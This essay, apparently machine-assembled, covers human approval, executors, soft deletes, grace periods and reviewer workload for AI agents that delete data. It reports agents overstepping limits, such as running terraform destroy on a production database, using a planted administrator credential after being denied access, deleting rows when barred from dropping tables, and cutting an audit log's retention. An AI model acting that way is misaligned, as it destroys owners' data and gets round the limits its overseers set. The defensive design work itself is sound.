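Refusing only vol-03 makes sense if the volumes are independent. Alice judged each one separately, and a change to vol-03 is no reason to keep vol-08. A rule that refused the whole batch would also block many batches. If each volume has a 5% chance of changing while the approval waits, and the changes are independent, about 40% of ten-volume batches will contain at least one change (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Alice would then have to review mostly the same list again, with less attention each time.

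Refusing the whole batch is better if the volumes belong together. For example, a database may be spread across two volumes, so deleting one makes the other useless. Refusing the whole batch is also better if the approval rests on a single claim about all the volumes. If Alice approved ten deletions because "the test cluster was shut down last month", but one of the volumes was attached to a running service this morning, that casts doubt on all ten deletions.

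A list of identifiers doesn't show which case applies. The approval screen should let the approver choose, and the approval should record that choice. If the approver doesn't choose, refusing the whole batch is the safer default. If the volumes must be deleted all together or not at all, the executor should revalidate all ten before deleting any, because each delete call to a cloud service is a separate operation and a problem with the seventh won't restore the first six.

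### Names and search patterns

All of this is easier when the approval covers fixed identifiers. Suppose Alice had approved deleting a volume called "staging-scratch". Somebody could delete that volume and create another with the same name, and the approval would appear to cover the new one. Several of the advisories Santos-Grueiro collected involve a name that came to refer to something else. In one, the user approved a working directory that was actually a link, and somebody then pointed the link at another directory. In another, the user approved a command by name, and a changed search path made the computer run a different program.

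A search pattern is even less specific. If Alice approved "all staging volumes unused for 30 days", the executor might find fourteen when it runs, including four she has never seen. A pattern is still convenient for finding candidates, as long as the agent turns the results into a list of identifiers before it files the request.

The volume vol-05 keeps its identifier even if somebody erases it and loads a new dataset, so the approval should also include something that changes with the contents, such as the time of the last write for a volume or a fingerprint of the contents for a file.

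### Crashes and retries

Suppose the executor deletes vol-01 and vol-04 but crashes before it records the second result. When it restarts, the record contains a result for vol-01 and none for the other eight volumes, so the executor cannot determine from the record whether vol-04 still exists.

The executor writes the claim from the fifth step to permanent storage before the first deletion, so after a restart it can tell that a run began and didn't finish. The claim also prevents a second executor from starting its own run. Xu and colleagues build their system, CapLease, around the same idea. Each use of an approval goes from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed", and only one process can move it to "prepared".

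To continue safely, the executor needs a unique request identifier, usually called an idempotency key. CapLease computes it from the approval's record, the particular use of that approval and the tool, so a retry always produces the same key. The executor sends the key with every call. A service that supports such keys records the ones it has handled, and if it receives one again, it returns the earlier result without repeating the operation. The executor can therefore safely repeat the call for vol-04, then revalidate and delete the other seven remaining volumes.

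CapLease relies on the service to honour the key. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted CapLease at twelve points in the process, across 12,000 test runs. They found no duplicate effects when the service honoured the key, but duplicates appeared with a service that ignored it.

Deletion by fixed identifier is safer to repeat than most operations. If the service never reuses identifiers, a second call to delete vol-04 fails because the volume no longer exists, and the executor can record it as gone. Repeating a payment, by contrast, takes more money. Deletions become dangerous to repeat when the target depends on the current state. For example, "Delete the oldest backup" removes a different backup each time it runs. A reused name or a search pattern can also match something new the second time, which is another reason to resolve both into identifiers before anyone approves the deletion.

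Agents also cause retries. Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome uncertain each time. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, and 46% in runs that timed out.

A single-use token doesn't prevent this repetition if the system issues a new token for each new proposal. In the tests, a system that tracked only tokens issued a new one every time. CapLease tracks the approval itself, so it matches a repeated proposal to the existing record. In the staging example, an agent that never received confirmation might file a second request for the same ten volumes. The store should recognise the list and return the result of the first request, so Alice doesn't have to read the list again.

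### Guarded Commits

Two designs published in 2026 cover large parts of this procedure. In Guarded Commits, the executor is an "adapter" that alone holds the credential for an irreversible action. The approver's decision goes into a ledger that the system can add to but not alter, together with the evidence on the approver's screen. Before it acts, the adapter checks four conditions:

1. The workflow passed through the required approval step on the path it actually took.
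2. The decision was made under the policy version and the ledger contents that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The item about to be acted on has the approved fingerprint, after any edit.
4. If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, it passes a further set of tests, and the system has written a new record for it.

The first condition matters in workflows with branches. An agent might reach the delete step through an ordinary cleanup or through an error-handling routine added later, and an approval step on the cleanup branch doesn't cover deletions made through the error-handling branch.

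Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on past decisions instead of a running system. They reconstructed its records from 271,035 public traces, made up of 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 translations and 1,447 writing suggestions. The recomputed fingerprint matched in all 252,386 cases where the original content was available. The software that checks for missing approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows. These results are good evidence that the record-keeping works, but not that it prevents harm, and none of the traces concerns deleting stored data.

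The most useful results for deletions are about reusing approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had repeated an earlier decision whenever the recorded context was identical. For writing suggestions, this would have avoided 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the repeated decisions would have differed from what the person decided. A separate rule let short, low-risk translations skip review, but in roughly 63% of the cases this added, the result differed from the human decision. The ledger made it possible to trace these extra disagreements to that rule. People's taste in writing probably varies more than their judgement about disks, but an identical record still doesn't guarantee an identical decision, which supports using each deletion approval only once.

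The second condition fixes the policy version, which makes it easy to establish later which rules applied. For deletions, the drawback is that if the team tightens a rule after the transaction begins, the change doesn't apply to that transaction. The four conditions also don't include checking the target again. An adapter that checked only these conditions would send the delete call for vol-03, since the approved list hadn't changed. The design therefore needs revalidation, including a second run of the current policy, before it is suitable for deletions.

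Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a valid record doesn't mean the approver was right, and that their design, like any other of this kind, depends on keeping the credential away from the agent.

### EffectMatch

An approved action can also do more than anyone expected. In many databases, deleting one customer's record automatically deletes every order linked to it, even if the command mentions only the customer. The PocketOS deletion reached the backups in a similar way. *Beyond Approved Actions*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes EffectMatch, a system developed at the Harbin Institute of Technology that compares an action's actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent.

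The application first writes down the set of changes that it approves, *A*. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state, an expiry time and a single execution, and claims it before the action starts. It then runs the command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo as a whole. While the transaction is open, EffectMatch collects every change the command caused, including those made by automatic rules inside the database. This gives a second set, *E*, and there are three possible results:

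- exact, if *E* is complete and *E* = *A*
- diverged, if *E* is complete and *E* ≠ *A*
- indeterminate, if EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete

The system makes the changes permanent only if they exactly match what was approved and a final check confirms that the conditions still hold. Otherwise, it undoes them and saves the decision so that later steps don't proceed as if the action had succeeded. For example, if the approved set contained only one customer but the command also deleted 40 orders, the system would undo all 41 deletions.

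In three database tasks, the researchers added hidden changes, removed rows or altered values without changing the submitted command. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs and completed all nine correct ones, while rules that examined only the command let all 27 faulty runs through. In twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch rejected all 117 faulty results and kept all 36 correct ones. It also made no errors in a larger test with 206 tasks, but the approved set in that test came from an earlier correct run, so the test doesn't show whether a team can write the right answer in advance.

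The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the comparison of results, the system accepted every faulty run in the first two sets of tasks. Without the single-use rule, a repeated approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 trials.

EffectMatch handles crashes more cautiously than CapLease. In 90 runs, the process stopped after saving the correct data but before recording the result. EffectMatch blocked all further work in every one of these runs, and someone would have had to reconcile the records before it could continue. CapLease would resume with the same key. For deletions, resuming is reasonable if the executor can check with the service whether each target still exists. Otherwise, stopping is better.

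EffectMatch gives its strongest protection only where it can hold changes back. The database version requires a restricted configuration in which the team has registered every relevant table and automatic rule, and it locks those tables until the transaction ends. Outside services often don't let EffectMatch hold changes back, so it can only limit the request it sends and inspect the result afterwards. It can't reverse what they have done. These limits usually apply to deleting a cloud volume. EffectMatch could therefore stop an agent from deleting the wrong rows inside vol-05, but if the storage service deletes vol-05 and its backups together, EffectMatch would detect this only after the call.

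## Grace periods and undo as a second protection

The executor deleted nine volumes. The next morning, a monthly load test failed because its input data was on vol-11, one of the nine. The test had last run 31 days earlier, so the volume had been idle just long enough to look unused. The policy engine, Alice and the executor had all checked vol-11, but nobody had recorded that the test needed it.

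The team can recover vol-11 because the storage service uses soft deletes. In a soft delete, the service marks the data as deleted and hides it from normal use, but keeps it restorable for a fixed time called the grace period. When the grace period ends, the service purges the data, or permanently removes it. An engineer restores vol-11 and reruns the test. If a storage service has no soft delete, the executor can imitate one by cutting off access to the volume and sending the real delete call some days later.

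Approval depends on someone's judgement about what the data is for. If that judgement is wrong, a grace period leaves time to recover the data after deletion, provided someone notices the loss in time. The grace period saved vol-11 because a test happened to run the next day, and a failed test is hard to miss.

### Railway's 48 hours

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer found that a database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer then used the volumeDelete call to delete the volume that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, because the 48-hour delay covered only deletions made from the dashboard, for which Railway emailed the customer a restoration link.

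After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab announced that all deletions, including those made through the API, would be soft deletes for 48 hours. Railway also began delaying backup deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had described any changes of its own.

If the PocketOS agent sent the same call today, Crane could undo the deletion himself within minutes. But a 48-hour grace period is short for an agent that works unattended. If the agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening, the period ends on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work.

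### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides some evidence on how often people notice such losses and can reverse them. The researchers collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

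In the 207 reports that describe confirmed damage or a working attack, agents deleted files in 39% of cases, overwrote them in 44% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. The 40% includes some leaks, which cannot be undone, so the share for deletions alone may differ.

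Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, and later in 10%. In 8% they never noticed, typically because the agent had silently leaked a secret. These figures look encouraging for grace periods, but public reports probably understate how often a loss goes unnoticed for weeks, because people can report a lost file only after they discover it's missing.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. This is a good reason to have a grace period, which still works after a user has stopped reading requests.

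The researchers also built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in the agent's view but leaves the original on disk. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

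In each of 11 test tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate (99% against 98%).

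The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. Software answered the permission prompts in place of a user, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the three cases the agent accepted.

If nobody reviews an agent's changes, YoloFS never applies them to the original files, whereas soft-deleted data disappears when its grace period ends. Holding changes back is therefore safer where a team can do it, but a team that rents cloud volumes usually can't put a layer like YoloFS underneath them. YoloFS still needs a user's approval, but only once, after the work, when the user can see the actual effects.

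### Undo inside a database

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how much damage remains after using the undo features built into a database. They built the same artificial shop in nine database systems and gave agents tasks with a hidden hazard, such as freeing space on a disk that was 95% full. Every 50th record in the production data was protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected records were missing or altered beyond what the task required and the database's undo features couldn't restore them.

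The agents ran on small open models. The table covers five of the nine systems, with 432 trials each under default settings.

| Database | Loss before undo | Loss after undo | Loss of original records after undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

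Agents lost data in Cassandra about as often as in PostgreSQL, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds. It has no comparable undo for emptying a table or deleting individual rows, so those losses could not be undone this way. The researchers tried the undo within seconds, but a person who noticed the loss ten minutes later would have been too late. MySQL's default change log could have helped on a real server, but the researchers had cleared it before each trial.

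The last column is lower for PostgreSQL and MySQL because agents often destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored next to the original. Across all nine databases, agents destroyed only the backup in 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss. In 154 of those 215, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, the agent dropped the backup to free disk space. A grace period gives weak protection here because no application fails when its backup disappears.

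A separate part of the study applied 22 scripted mistakes to four relational databases without a model. With no preparation, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL caused permanent loss. With the vendor's minimum recommended backup, none did, and the other three databases also recovered all their protected records. This shows that the recommended procedures work, but a real team would usually recover less, because the researchers made the backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between.

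When the agent trials were repeated with restricted permissions, removing the commands that wipe whole databases cut the number of Valkey trials with lost original records from 48 to 0. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21, because agents could still delete rows. In the free-space task, agents that weren't allowed to empty or drop a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

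The percentages may not apply to stronger models, since the four main models had 8 to 12 billion parameters and ran on one laptop. The permanent loss rate also varied as much between these models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases. Kaya and colleagues make a database tool, and they added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results. But both undo features are documented defaults, so the large difference between Cassandra and PostgreSQL is unlikely to be caused by the test design.

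### The DataTalks.Club snapshot

An agent can delete the backups along with the data, as happened in February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a second website alongside the course platform. Terraform creates and destroys cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to this setup mistake.

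Grigorev stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command destroyed the production database, the network and the servers.

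Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he didn't know that the list of targets had changed. An approval screen that named the production database might well have alerted him.

The automated snapshots were gone too. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support team found a snapshot he couldn't see in his console. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows. As with PocketOS, a copy the agent couldn't reach saved the data, but the customer didn't know about it and couldn't restore it without the provider's help.

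He has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He has also turned on deletion protection. Although he had recovered the data from a copy, he still added human approval. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action himself.

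### Whether undo makes approval unnecessary

There is a good argument for dropping approval wherever undo exists. People approve most of the dangerous commands they see in routine work, and a broken service is much easier to recognise than a request that will break one. Approval also interrupts someone for every deletion, whereas undo needs a person only when something has gone wrong. The YoloFS paper makes a similar case for letting agents change files without asking first if the user can reverse the changes. Relying on undo works well if someone can notice a mistake and reverse it before it does much harm.

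A cleanup agent, however, looks for data that nobody has used recently, and people are slow to notice when such data disappears. The mapping service writes to vol-07 about every 92 days, and its last write was 41 days before the request. If Alice hadn't remembered the service, its next backup would have failed about 51 days after the request, seven weeks after a 48-hour grace period would have ended.

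The same problem affects any rarely used data. Suppose a job uses a volume every 92 days, and an agent deletes the volume at a random time after its 30th idle day. The next use is between 0 and 62 days away. A 48-hour grace period has about a 3% chance of including that use (2/62), and a 14-day period has about a 23% chance. The team would need a 62-day grace period to be sure. Rare use makes the volume look safe to delete and delays the discovery of the mistake, so approval and a short grace period can easily fail together.

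Hiding data can cause a long outage even if the data can be restored, because any service that depends on it fails immediately. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reported that a script accidentally deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes in April 2022 (Atlassian, 2022). One team had asked another to remove an old app but had supplied the identifiers of whole sites. A colleague had reviewed the script but not the identifiers. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process.

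Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. Yet some customers were offline for up to 14 days, because the company had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites at once. The deletion had also removed some customers' contact details, so they could not file support tickets in the usual way. A soft delete would probably have sped up the restoration, but the sites would still have gone offline immediately.

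Keeping deleted data also costs money. If the nine volumes hold 2,000 GB and storage costs $0.10 per GB a month, keeping them for 48 hours costs about $13, and keeping them for 62 days costs about $413. That is modest for nine volumes, but a team that discards thousands of test volumes a week may not want to pay to keep them all. Soft deletion doesn't free any space until the purge, so someone with a full disk has a reason to look for a way to delete permanently.

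The law requires some data to be purged. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and the organisation generally has a month to respond. A grace period of a few days fits within that limit, but hiding the data indefinitely does not erase it. The European Data Protection Board's review of the right to erasure, EDPB (2026), drew on responses from 764 organisations and found that some used ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting data. EDPB's summary of the review lists the lack of proper internal procedures for handling requests as another recurring problem. A team that adds soft deletes needs a procedure for purging this data on time, and for erasing it again if someone later restores an old backup.

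### Which deletions need only undo

Undo alone is enough when someone would notice the loss within the grace period, a temporary outage would do little harm, and the team has tested the restoration. Rule 3 of the staging policy, which allows deletion without human approval, doesn't rely on a short grace period because it requires a tested backup. The team must also keep that backup for longer than the data usually goes between uses.

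| Deletion | Suitable protection |
| --- | --- |
| Build output and caches that software can recreate | Undo alone |
| A test volume that a daily job uses | Undo alone, with a grace period of about a week |
| Data that people or services use monthly or less often | Approval, and a grace period longer than the interval between uses |
| Data that a live service needs | Approval and a grace period |
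| Backups | Approval, a grace period and a separate copy |
| Personal data that someone has asked to have erased | Approval, then a purge within the legal deadline |

These recommendations follow from how each protection fails. None of the studies compares undo alone with undo and approval on the same deletions.

### A separate permission for the purge

A grace period protects data only if the agent or executor can't skip it. In ClickHouse, adding SYNC to a drop command removes the 480-second window. Atlassian's script also had a setting that determined whether a deletion was recoverable. TechRadar quotes the company's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, as saying that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, which the company sometimes had to do for legal compliance. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, he wrote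 that staff had run it in the wrong mode and with the wrong identifiers.

Atlassian promised to block any deletion of customer data that had not first gone through a soft delete. In a November progress update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced how many services could execute deletions and was preparing a control called "Site Delayed Deletion".

For the staging volumes, the executor's credential should allow soft deletion but not purging. A separate component should hold the purge credential, and neither the agent nor the executor should be able to read it. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with restricted permissions, agents saw a planted administrator credential 106 times and used it in 24 of those trials, mostly after the database had denied them access to something. Restoring data is much less risky, so the engineers should be able to do it without asking anyone.

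Changing how long data is kept must also require the purge permission. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent trying to free space cut the retention time of a production audit log from seven days to four. An agent that could shorten the grace period for vol-11 from 48 hours to zero could permanently delete it without a purge command.

The purge should have its own pending action, which the request store creates when the grace period ends. The policy engine can approve it without a human if the original approval covered permanent removal and nobody has tried to use the data since the soft delete. A failed attempt to open a volume is strong evidence that something still needs it, so the engine should keep the volume and ask its owner. Vol-11 has been restored, so the purge request lists only the other eight volumes.

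## What the separation costs in time and workflow design

Direct invocation would have deleted the nine staging volumes within seconds. In the example, deletion took several hours, nearly all of it spent waiting, first for Alice and then for the executor to start.

The delay has up to four parts. The policy engine checks the request, the request may wait for a person, that person reviews it, and the executor carries it out. If "escalated" means sent to a person, the average over all requests that end in a deletion is

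mean delay = policy time + share escalated × (wait + review) + execution time

Suppose the engine escalates 5% of requests, the approver takes 20 minutes to get to each one, and a review takes 33 seconds, the median time Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen. Human review then adds an average of 0.05 × 20.55 minutes, or about one minute, per request. The policy check adds milliseconds, and execution usually adds seconds, though a cloud provider can take a few minutes to finish removing a disk.

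Although the average is about a minute, 95 out of 100 requests finish almost at once and the other five take more than 20 minutes each. A job that files many requests in sequence will probably run into one of the slow ones. If each of 20 requests independently has a 5% chance of escalation, the chance that at least one stops for a person is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### How long a policy check takes

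Cedar's developers timed their open-source policy language against Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), using 100,000 random requests per measurement (*Cedar*, 2024). On a set of file-sharing permissions, Cedar's median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). Rego's took 76 to 676 microseconds, depending on how many users and files the test included. Even in the largest test, 99% of Rego's decisions finished within about 2 milliseconds.

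These times exclude work outside the decision itself, such as fetching data or handling a web request. Open Policy Agent has published a benchmark of an older version that also includes the time to prepare the input and the result. At 100 requests a second, the median was 0.6 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 6.6 milliseconds. At 4,000 requests a second, the slowest 1% took more than 0.3 seconds, but few teams will file that many deletion requests in a month.

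*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) measured a path closer to the one a deletion request takes, from receiving an agent's proposed action to writing the log entry. The median over 10,000 simulated runs was 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 for OPA's evaluation and 2.1 for decoding the request and fetching its context. The staging policy might take longer because it has to query a storage service about last use and a backup system about restore tests. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an ordinary agent action already takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, and a 20-minute wait is about 100,000 times as long as the median policy path, so a team can leave the policy check out of its estimates.

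### How much one approver can handle

At 33 seconds each, 200 reviews a day take 110 minutes, which few people can fit around their main job. Almost anyone has time for 10 a day, which take under six minutes.

The wait depends on how close the approver is to the limit. Suppose Alice gives reviews one hour of an eight-hour day, in short spells spread evenly through it. An hour is enough for about 109 reviews. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives the mean wait:

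mean wait = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of her review hour that the requests fill, and *s* is how much of the working day one review uses up on average. She spends an eighth of the day on reviews, so for a 33-second review *s* is 8 × 33 seconds, or 4.4 minutes.

| Requests a day | Share of the review hour used | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 55 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| About 87 | 80% | 18 minutes |
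| About 98 | 90% | 40 minutes |
| About 104 | 95% | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| About 108 | 99% | 7 hours 16 minutes |

Going from 98 requests a day to 104 doubles the wait. At 200 a day, about 91 more requests arrive each day than Alice can review, so the backlog grows until requests start to expire. Real waits would probably be longer, since agents tend to file requests in bursts and Alice is sometimes in meetings. The formula also ignores the time before she notices a new request. For an approver with ten requests a day, that delay is nearly the whole wait, so a better notification would help more than a second approver.

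The share of requests escalated therefore affects the mean delay in two ways, by determining how many requests wait for a human and how long each one waits. If agents file 1,000 requests a day and the engine escalates 5%, Alice gets 50, the mean wait is under 4 minutes, and the human part of the mean delay is 13 seconds. If a cautious colleague adds a rule that doubles the share to 10%, she gets 100, the mean wait rises to 48 minutes, and the human part of the mean delay grows about 23-fold, to almost 5 minutes.

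Heavy load also affects how well people review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. It argues that the second provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome, because its reviewer tires and starts approving everything. It reports that safety was highest at an escalation rate below 100%. The best rate depends on a team's approvers and on how often its agents make mistakes, so each team has to measure its own.

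*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists what to track: the age of the queue, approvals per hour, review time per item, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load passes a set threshold, the team adds reviewers or pauses its low-priority agents. Cleanup agents are easy to pause because leaving a staging environment untidy for a few days does no harm.

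### What the agent does while it waits

After filing a deletion request, an agent can block, keeping its process running until the answer comes. It can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the deletion, or save its state, stop, and resume later.

Blocking is the simplest to program and suits a person at the keyboard who will answer in seconds, but it works badly for a 20-minute wait. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service for hosting agents, automatically ends a session after 15 idle minutes, according to AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. If Alice took 20 minutes to approve, the session would already have ended. An agent that waits in its main thread can also stop answering the service's health checks, which ends the session too.

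The agent makes better use of the wait by doing work that doesn't depend on the deletion. For example, the cleanup agent could write its report on the remaining staging storage while Alice looks at the list. The request tool should return immediately with a request number and the status "awaiting approval", and the agent needs some way to check the status later. In the meantime, the agent must assume that the volumes still exist. If it assumes they are gone and starts a job that needs the freed space, the job will fail, and the agent may look for another way to free disk space.

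Stopping and resuming suits waits of hours or days, but requires the most machinery. Akka's *Durability and failure*, a guide from a company that sells software for long-running services, lists what a paused run has to keep:

- the step where it stopped, so that it continues instead of starting again
- the proposed action, its evidence and the policy that required a person
- who may decide
- the deadlines for escalation and expiry

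The pending action already contains most of this. The addition is the agent's position in its task, which can be large because it includes the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

Akka recommends fixing the list of approvers when the run pauses, so that a later change to permissions can't add someone. But somebody on the list may lose the right to approve during the wait, for example by moving to another team, so the executor also has to check the approver's current authority.

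Waiting for approval costs almost nothing in computing charges. Classmethod's *I tried implementing Slack approval button waiting with Lambda Durable Functions* describes an AWS service that lets a program wait up to a year for someone to press a button in a chat. Functions billed on demand incur no compute charge during the wait. The main burdens are the time people spend and the delay to work that can't proceed without the deletion.

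A deletion is often the last step of a task, so little may depend on it. After filing its request, the cleanup agent only has to report the result. It could instead end its run, and the request store could send the engineer the outcome directly, so the team wouldn't need to resume the agent.

### Three AWS mechanisms

AWS documents several ways to put a person between an agent and an action, and each keeps the waiting request somewhere different.

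| Mechanism | Where the request waits | How the answer comes back | Limit on the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step Functions callback | A paused workflow | An approval application returns a token | One year |
| Return of control | The application that called the agent | The application sends a result with the same identifier | The session's idle time |
| AgentCore asynchronous task | A background task in the agent's session | The task finishes | The session must keep reporting that it is busy |

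AWS Step Functions is a service for running workflows, which are fixed sequences of steps. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains the callback. When the workflow reaches the approval step, it generates a task token (a long random string), sends it to another program and pauses. For the staging volumes, that program would be the approval application, where Alice makes her decision. The application then calls SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure with the token. On success, the workflow moves on to its next step, which would be the executor. Standard workflows support this, but the faster Express workflows don't.

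This fits the design well because the agent needs only permission to start the workflow, and a later step holds the credential to delete. The token also needs protection, because an agent that could read it and call SendTaskSuccess could approve its own request.

Return of control is a feature of Amazon Bedrock Agents, another of the company's agent services. Normally the service runs the function that the model chooses. With return of control, it instead sends the function name, its arguments and an identifier to the calling application, whose developer decides how to handle them. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* gives an example in which the agent requests the weather in Seattle. The application looks it up and sends back "It's rainy in Seattle today" with the same identifier.

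An application could handle a delete call in the same way. It would receive the list of volumes, file a pending action and return the request number. It shouldn't hold the reply until Alice has decided, because AWS deletes a session's data after the session has been idle for a set time. The setting that sends calls to the application covers a whole group of functions, so a developer should put the delete function in its own group to keep harmless reads from being sent there too. Bedrock's simpler alternative, user confirmation, shows the user the function and its arguments and asks for a yes or no. AWS considers both options better suited to cases where the person using the application is also the approver.

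AgentCore's asynchronous tasks keep the agent's session alive during the wait for an approval, but they don't collect the approval. The agent's code registers a task when the wait starts and marks it complete when the wait ends. In between, the session reports "HealthyBusy" instead of "Healthy", which keeps the 15-minute limit from ending it, provided the report also includes a recent timestamp. AWS expects a separate mechanism to collect the approval while the task waits, typically a Step Functions callback.

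For deletions, the callback works best of the three when someone other than the user approves them. Return of control is a good way to build the request tool. A team could use return of control to catch the agent's delete call and a callback workflow to carry the request to Alice and the executor.

### When an approval doesn't wake the run

A system can record an approval correctly and still leave the agent stopped. Agno, a framework for building agents, pauses a run when the model calls a tool that needs approval. But according to Agno's *Resolve Approval*, recording the decision "updates the approval record without resuming the run". A developer has to make a separate call to continue the run or set up a program to do it. If nobody does, the approver sees "approved" while the agent stays paused, and a dashboard may not show that anything is wrong.

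In July 2026, the first version of a fix to approvals in the agent platform Clawith left the run unable to continue after a person had approved. Developers can easily miss such a bug if they only test whether the dangerous action stops, because that test will pass. The test also has to approve the action and confirm that it then happens once.

A lost wake-up message is less serious with a separate executor. The executor reads cleared requests from the store, so the deletion goes ahead whether or not the agent wakes up. The agent doesn't know its task is done, which is annoying but doesn't put data at risk. In a framework pause, the agent's own process makes the delete call, so if the message is lost, the approved deletion never happens.

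Products resume paused runs in different ways. ByteChef's *Human-in-the-Loop (Approval)* describes a workflow tool that saves the run, frees the worker running it and creates a signed link for resuming. The tool accepts the first response and rejects later ones. Gloo, which also runs agent workflows, saves the resume message and retries it until delivery succeeds. Retries can deliver the same message twice, so the resumed run must handle duplicates. The executor already does, because it claims each approval before acting.

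Agno also has an "audit" setting, which only logs the call and lets the run continue. A developer who used it for a delete tool would have a record of each deletion but no chance to stop it. Agno's external execution setting is closer to the design described here, because the tool hands the action to a system with its own approval process and the run pauses until that system responds.

### Timeouts, escalation and cancellation

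AWS lists approval workflows without a timeout as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely if the approver is away. It recommends a safe fallback when time runs out, usually blocking the operation. GitHub follows the same principle for automated jobs on code proposed by outside contributors. These jobs may need a maintainer's approval to run, and GitHub deletes any that have waited for more than 30 days. A deletion request needs a much shorter limit, such as the 24 hours in the staging example.

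The same default should apply when software fails to respond. In *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026), a database that has refused a request can query a separate Cedar service to check whether another rule permits it. If the service is unreachable, the refusal stands. Likewise, if the staging policy engine is down, a deletion request should stay at "requested" until it expires.

Step Functions has two timeouts that are easy to confuse. A heartbeat timeout ends the wait if no signal arrives within a set interval, such as ten minutes, but each signal restarts the clock. The total timeout runs out however many signals arrive, as AWS explains. Alice's request needs the total timeout to enforce its 24-hour expiry, because if the approval application sends regular heartbeats to show that it is working, a heartbeat timeout alone could leave the request open for up to a year.

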